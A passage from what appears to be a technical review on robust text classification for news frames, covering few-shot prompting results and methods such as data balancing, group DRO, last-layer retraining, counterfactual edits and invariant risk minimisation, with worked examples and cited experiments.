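Compared with the first column, pretraining on 31,960 labelled news articles added 2.3 points on average, while doubling the target labels added 4.8 and beat pretraining on every dataset. Doubling required at most 136 more labelled texts, including those for validation, and only 40 for the forum posts. Scores from such small samples depend on which texts they include, so the gap on any one dataset could be due to chance. Scores in the last column are also much higher than in the others, so a few dozen labels cannot replace a thousand.

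Whether a few labels help depends on the method. With eight labels per frame, plain fine-tuning of BERT scored between 0.22 and 0.48, well below P-tuning on every dataset. Fine-tuning has to train a new output layer from scratch, while a prompted model starts with the names of the frames.

Methods that train without target labels often still use some for validation. Hartmann and colleagues used 176 labelled forum posts to choose the settings of their networks, which reached a micro F1 of 0.548. P-tuning reached 0.64 with ten labelled posts from the same corpus for training and ten for validation. Most of that difference probably comes from P-tuning's use of BERT, a much stronger model than an LSTM. Without any labelled posts, an untrained prompt's top choice was correct for 67 percent of the posts it classified.

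## Methods for removing spurious cues

Domain adaptation requires text from the new domain. A developer who has none can still try to stop a classifier from relying on cues that are likely to fail there. The methods for doing this fall into six main families, and each requires some knowledge in advance.

| Method | How it works | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or reweighting | Makes the cue equally common with every label | To know which training texts contain the cue |
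| Group DRO | Minimises the loss of whichever group of texts has the highest loss | A group for every training text |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains only the final layer, on balanced data | A small set of texts sorted into groups |
| Training against a cue-only model | Leaves the classifier little to gain from the cue | A model that predicts the label from the cue alone |
| Edited examples | Adds copies in which only the cue or only the label changes | Someone to write the edits and check the labels |
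| Invariant risk minimisation | Penalises patterns that differ between training domains | Several domains in which the cue's strength varies |

As before, a group is usually a combination of label and cue.

Removing a cue may not raise accuracy on a random test sample, because the cue is as useful in that sample as it was in training. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) therefore separates test sentences in which a cue helps from those in which it misleads, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. Most of the gains reported for these methods are on misleading examples. Texts on a new policy issue include both kinds, so overall accuracy would improve less than accuracy on the misleading examples alone.

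### Balancing "wages"

In the earlier example of 1,000 articles, "wages" matches the label in 900:

| | Economic | Other frames |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "wages" | 450 | 50 |
| Lacks "wages" | 50 | 450 |

To balance the word "wages", a developer sorts the articles by whether they contain it and whether they are labeled Economic, then keeps 50 from each of the four groups and discards the other 800. The share of "wages" articles that are Economic falls from 90 to 50 percent, so the word alone no longer predicts the frame. Giving it a large weight no longer improves accuracy in training, which makes the classifier more likely to learn a better rule.

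Balancing the articles on "wages" also changes how well other words predict the frame. Suppose that, regardless of frame, "employers" appears in 80 percent of the articles with "wages" and 10 percent of those without. Before balancing, 365 of the 450 articles with "employers" are Economic, or 81 percent. After balancing, 45 of 90 are, or 50 percent. The developer has unintentionally removed a second cue, and the classifier can no longer learn from these articles that those about employers and wages are usually about economics. A reader who saw only the headline "Employers discuss wages" would use that association to guess the frame.

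Balancing can also strengthen a cue. Suppose "salaries" appears in 60 percent of the Economic articles that lack "wages" and in 10 percent of all other articles. Balancing raises the share of "salaries" articles that are Economic from 60 percent to 78 percent, because the Economic articles that remain more often use a different word for pay.

Reweighting keeps all 1,000 articles and counts each exception nine times, but a large model can memorise the exceptions, as the earlier results on overparameterised models showed.

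Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that, when the groups are known, simply balancing the data across them matched the best specialised methods on common benchmarks. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer with few group labels should therefore probably save them for validation.

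Classifying frames requires many more groups than these benchmarks have. If each group combines a frame with the presence or absence of each cue word, fifteen frames and one word make 30 groups, and fifteen frames and ten words make 15 × 2¹⁰, or 15,360. The Media Frames Corpus has 5,933 articles on immigration, so with ten words most of the groups would be empty.

### Irrelevant and necessary cues

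Balancing works differently for a cue like "Monday", which is irrelevant to the label, than for one like "not", which a reader needs but can't rely on alone. Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue using RoBERTa-large and MNLI. For the irrelevant cue, they added a pair of exclamation marks to some hypotheses. For the necessary cue, they used word overlap, which they counted as high if more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words were also in the premise and low if less than 20 percent were.

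They trained the model on only one group at a time, such as high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on the other group. For exclamation marks, the choice of group made little difference. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the second sentence followed from the first, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different skills, since a high-overlap pair may require recognising that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This is a harder test than ordinary balancing, which would keep both groups in the training data.

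Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each cue from the trained model's representations. They used a measure based on Voita and Titov's description-length method, in which a higher number means the cue is easier to read.

| Training method | Exclamation marks | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Balancing by discarding examples | 10.2 | 3.6 |
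| Group DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Training against a cue-only model | 42.9 | 4.2 |

Balancing made the exclamation marks much less prominent in the model's representations, but word overlap was as easy to detect there as before. Joshi and colleagues explain that the model still needs overlap as part of a more complex feature, just as a reader has to recognize "not" to understand "not good". Finding "wages" in the representations of a frame classifier trained on balanced data would therefore not show that balancing had failed.

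Deleting the cue from the representations is riskier. Joshi and colleagues used a method that trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction it relied on, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, but the model's accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had also fallen sharply. Deleting the exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy. *UNMASK* used a similar method to erase the cues it had confirmed in BERT, which include word overlap and negation. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 percentage points.

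Most of the strongest frame words are necessary cues, so deleting them would probably do similar damage to a frame classifier. Deletion is better suited to newspaper names, dates and other details that no coder would use to identify a frame.

### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't solve the problem in general. If a developer balances only single words, a model can still use pairs of words, as in their example of "very good" and "not good". If the developer balances pairs too, the model may have nothing left to learn.

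They illustrate the second point with a task in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding every combination again with the opposite label, so the pairs no longer predict the label. Similarly, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would remove everything a model could learn, including combinations a classifier should use, such as "depress" and "wages" in "Illegal workers depress wages".

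Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that some balancing improves generalisation and leave open whether a useful middle ground exists. Their stronger objection is that full balancing removes the default interpretations that readers need. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers may have good reason to remove.

They propose three alternatives:

- **Richer contexts.** Dataset developers would deliberately collect negation, sarcasm, metaphor and other constructions that change what a word conveys. For frames, this could mean looking for articles about wages whose main frame is Quality of life or Fairness and equality.
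- **Abstaining or asking.** The model would decline to answer when the text doesn't settle the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a review whose writer was greatly surprised by a film, without saying whether the surprise was pleasant. It answered "positive" with 99.99 percent confidence. This is only one example, but it shows that a developer can't simply refer low-confidence articles to a human coder and expect to catch every failure.
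- **Less fine-tuning.** A prompted model, or one that sees only a few examples, has less opportunity to learn a dataset's accidental cues. It may still use cues from pretraining.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts, so good results on 900 easy articles can hide bad results on 100 exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised

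the highest value, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

Training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. A classifier with a low worst-group loss will also have a low loss on any new mixture of the same groups. This guarantee applies to a newspaper that has the same kinds of "wages" articles in different proportions, but not to articles on a new issue that resemble none of the groups.

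Sagawa and colleagues divided 206,175 MNLI training pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The smallest group had 1,521 pairs. When they trained BERT until it fitted almost every example, worst-group accuracy was 66.4 percent with group DRO and 65.7 percent with ordinary training. Group DRO barely helped because it works by reducing the loss on the worst group, and the training loss was already near zero in every group. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7 percent with group DRO and 66.0 percent with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4 and 82.8 percent, respectively.

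Even with early stopping, a classifier that does well on a small group's few training examples may not do well on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer chooses. A group of 20 articles would get a correction ten times as large as a group of 2,000.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on a cue may still have learned the right feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image network to separate land birds from water birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95 percent of the training photographs. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8 percent, but the same network reached 93.7 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time. It had therefore learned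 to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer on a small set in which the cue doesn't predict the label. They found that held-out data worked significantly better for this than reused training data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the retraining set has to be balanced by group, so someone still has to identify the cue.

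Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the final layer, so retraining that layer cannot recover them. They improved worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from all layers. This loss of information may partly explain the uneven results on text in *UNMASK*, where retraining the final layer was the best method for toxic comments, but on MNLI it did not help RoBERTa and lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points. Nobody seems to have measured whether an encoder's final layer contains enough information about an article's overall frame, as opposed to its vocabulary, for retraining that layer to work.

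### Training against a model that sees only the cue

Another approach is to first train a separate model on the cue alone. The developer then trains the main classifier, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to add up to one. After training, the developer drops the cue-only model and uses the main classifier by itself.

In the example of 1,000 articles, a cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the 900 articles that fit the cue and 0.1 for the 100 exceptions. The main classifier starts at 0.5, so the combined probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1. The 900 articles each push the main classifier's weight for "wages" up by 0.1 and the exceptions each push it down by 0.9, so the net push is zero from the start. The harder feature gets the same push of 18 as in ordinary training after the classifier had fitted the cue.

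The method can overcorrect. As the main classifier learns the harder feature, it has to offset the cue-only model's mistakes on the exceptions. Once the harder feature adds 2.2 to the score for the correct label, the upward pushes on the weight for "wages" total about 11 and the downward pushes total 50. The weight becomes negative, and after the developer drops the cue-only model, the main classifier treats "wages" as evidence against the Economic frame.

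Something like this may have happened with toxic comments in *UNMASK*. BERT classifiers made different errors when trained against two sets of cues, one that included words for religions and other identities and one that consisted only of insults. For each of the eight identities tested, BERT trained against the first set was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones.

Some methods don't require the researcher to name the cue. They first train an ordinary or deliberately biased model and treat its errors as likely exceptions to the cue. They then train a second model with more weight on those examples. This is less promising for frames, because coders often disagree about the primary frame. Many of the first model's errors would be articles with debatable labels, and the second round of training would give those articles extra weight.

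### Editing examples

Edited examples come in two types. One type changes the label while altering as little else as possible. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (2021) describes how Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to turn positive film reviews negative with minimal edits. The original and the edited review share the film, the actors and most of the wording, so none of these can predict the label within the pair.

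Researchers disagree about whether training on edited examples improves accuracy in new domains. A fair test compares edited examples with an equal number of ordinary ones, as *CORE* (2022) does for edits written by GPT-3. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran such a comparison on SNLI and found that models trained on the edited data generalised no better. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), by Joshi and He, suggests that the edits focus a model on the features people happened to change, so it may neglect other useful ones.

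The other type changes the cue and keeps the label. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) added biographies with the subject's gender reversed to the training data of a classifier that predicts professions. This was meant to make the classifier treat men and women more alike, and it slightly improved accuracy. This is the easiest case because gender is irrelevant to the label.

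*LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, 2025) reports the trial closest to framing, which tested label-preserving edits on slanted news. Wessel used GPT-3.5 to find words in six categories, such as gender, religion and politicians' names, and suggest replacements from an opposing group. "Left-wing" might become "right-wing", while the sentence kept its label of biased or unbiased. This expanded the dataset from 3,673 sentences to 14,659. Wessel then trained one RoBERTa classifier on the original dataset and another on the expanded one, and tested both on 1,900 other sentences, half of them biased. The table gives average F1 scores.

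| Category of words | Original data | With edited copies | Variation within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | Fell |
| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | Unchanged |
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.86 | Unchanged |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | Fell |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | Fell |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | Fell |

Wessel treats variation in performance within a category as the main sign of reliance on cues, since a classifier that ignores gender should do equally well on sentences about men and women. By that measure, the edits helped in four categories. But for gender, the classifier became consistent by scoring 0.54 on all three subgroups, little better than chance. Consistency and average performance both clearly improved only for political affiliation.

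Some edits may also have changed the correct label. Wessel's example is "She is caring and nurturing", which no longer expresses a stereotype if "he" replaces "she". The test used the same categories of words as the edits, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would do better on a new topic or newspaper.

Some edits of this kind are safe for framing, such as replacing one politician's name with another, but edits that change only the frame are much harder to write. For example, changing "Illegal workers depress wages" to "Illegal workers deserve equal wages" keeps most of the words and moves the frame from Economic towards Fairness and equality. But it also turns a claim about the labour market into a demand, so a classifier could learn to use the word "deserve" instead.

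Changing the primary frame of a whole article may require rewriting most of it. Even then, readers may not recognise the new frame, as Chan and colleagues found with articles they commissioned.

### Comparing several training domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between training domains to identify unreliable cues. Suppose "wages" predicts the right label for 90 percent of articles in one newspaper and 70 percent in another. If the word were the only feature, its best weight would be ln 9, or 2.2, in the first newspaper and ln(7/3), or 0.85, in the second, so no single weight would be best for both. A feature that is right 80 percent of the time in both newspapers has the same best weight, 1.4, in each.

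The usual version of IRM minimises this sum over the training domains:

loss in the domain + k × (slope of that loss)²

The slope measures how the loss would change if the developer multiplied all the classifier's scores by a number slightly above 1. It is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that domain. With "wages" as the only feature, the slope can be zero in both newspapers only if the word's weight is zero. The constant k sets how strongly training penalises cues that vary.

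*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news topics and film plots. The researchers added cues whose strength differed between two training domains, then reversed the cues in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed data by 7 to 58 percentage points in all nine combinations of dataset and cue type, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. On news topics with one type of cue, IRM raised accuracy from 42 to 80 percent on the reversed data and lowered it from 81 to 77 percent on data like the training data.

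Complete reversal is an extreme test, and IRM's gain was smaller with a more natural mix. Grunenwald and colleagues also inserted actors' names into film reviews, as Eshuijs and colleagues had done. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57 to 67 percent, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 76 to 72 percent. A weaker penalty raised accuracy over all the test conditions by less than one percentage point. These experiments kept the encoder frozen, so they don't show what IRM would do when a developer fine-tunes the whole model. A fully fine-tuned model might be able to satisfy the penalty by memorising examples.

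### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Much of the earlier evidence was less favourable to such methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and gradient reversal, on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time for testing. They tuned every method in the same way and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best alternatives. On four of the datasets, it beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, although part of this lead may come from using larger networks than most earlier researchers did.

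Their explanation is mainly about how developers choose settings such as k. Without labelled data from the new domain, a developer can't see which setting works best there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. One option is to leave out each training domain in turn and pick the setting that does best on the domains left out. One entrant in the Arabic stance competition did something similar by leaving out whole targets.

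Later studies of text mostly found similar results, including two from 2021 that Grunenwald and colleagues describe. IRM showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of real domain shifts that includes text. Dranker, He and Belinkov found that IRM helped little on MNLI when they used the dataset's natural genres as training domains, but worked better when they built domains that differed in how common a known cue was. IRM doesn't require a developer to label the cue, but it may work well only if the developer knows enough about the cue to choose suitable domains.

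Framing corpora have natural domains, because their articles come from different issues and newspapers. But IRM's penalty applies to good evidence as well as spurious cues when the strength of that evidence depends on how common each frame is. In the earlier example, "arrested" is much stronger evidence of the crime frame for immigration than for same-sex marriage, because crime stories are more common among immigration articles. IRM would therefore discourage a classifier from using the word. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the labels in equal proportions.

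### Correcting a prompted model's answers

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a method that works without retraining the model or knowing the cue in advance. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word that indicated the patient's gender changed the answer in 10 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

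The method measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at each layer. If an early layer and the last layer favor the same answer, and the last layer favors it clearly more strongly, the method raises that answer's score. If both layers favor "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it shifts the scores towards "no". Otherwise it makes no change.

This corrected 17.7 percent of the wrong answers but made 1.3 percent of the right ones wrong. Because most answers were already right, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The share of summaries whose answer depended on the gender word fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent overall, but it rose for two diseases. The corrections seemed to act mainly on the cue, since they fixed 20 percent of the errors that depended on gender and 5 percent of the others.

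Sakib and colleagues tested only biomedical text and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method has two settings that a developer must choose for each model and dataset, using some labelled examples. Most of the tests had two possible answers. In a small test with three, the method changed 5.8 percent of the right answers to wrong ones, so its performance with fifteen frames is hard to predict.

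### What could be tried on frames

No one seems to have directly tested any of the six families of methods on news frames. The closest experiments had other aims. Mou and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide the policy issue from a frame classifier, but combined it with pretraining on frame words. Jumle balanced the number of training paragraphs per frame by translating paragraphs into German or French and back. This increased the paragraphs with the rarest frame from 26 to 250, but translated copies have much the same content as the originals, so they would mostly keep any accidental cues.

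The most practical trial would use the policy issue as the cue, because the Media Frames Corpus already records it for every article. Fifteen frames and six issues make 90 groups, and a developer could apply balancing, group DRO or last-layer retraining to them without any new annotation. The trial would test these methods on an issue left out of training and compare them with ordinary training.

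But some of those groups are tiny, such as the 20 crime stories about same-sex marriage. At the corpus's usual rate of agreement between coders, another coder would have labelled six or seven of the 20 differently. Group DRO would weight these articles heavily if their loss stayed high, whether because the classifier was relying on the issue's vocabulary or because the labels were debatable. A developer would need to have the smallest groups coded again before using them to decide what the classifier should learn.
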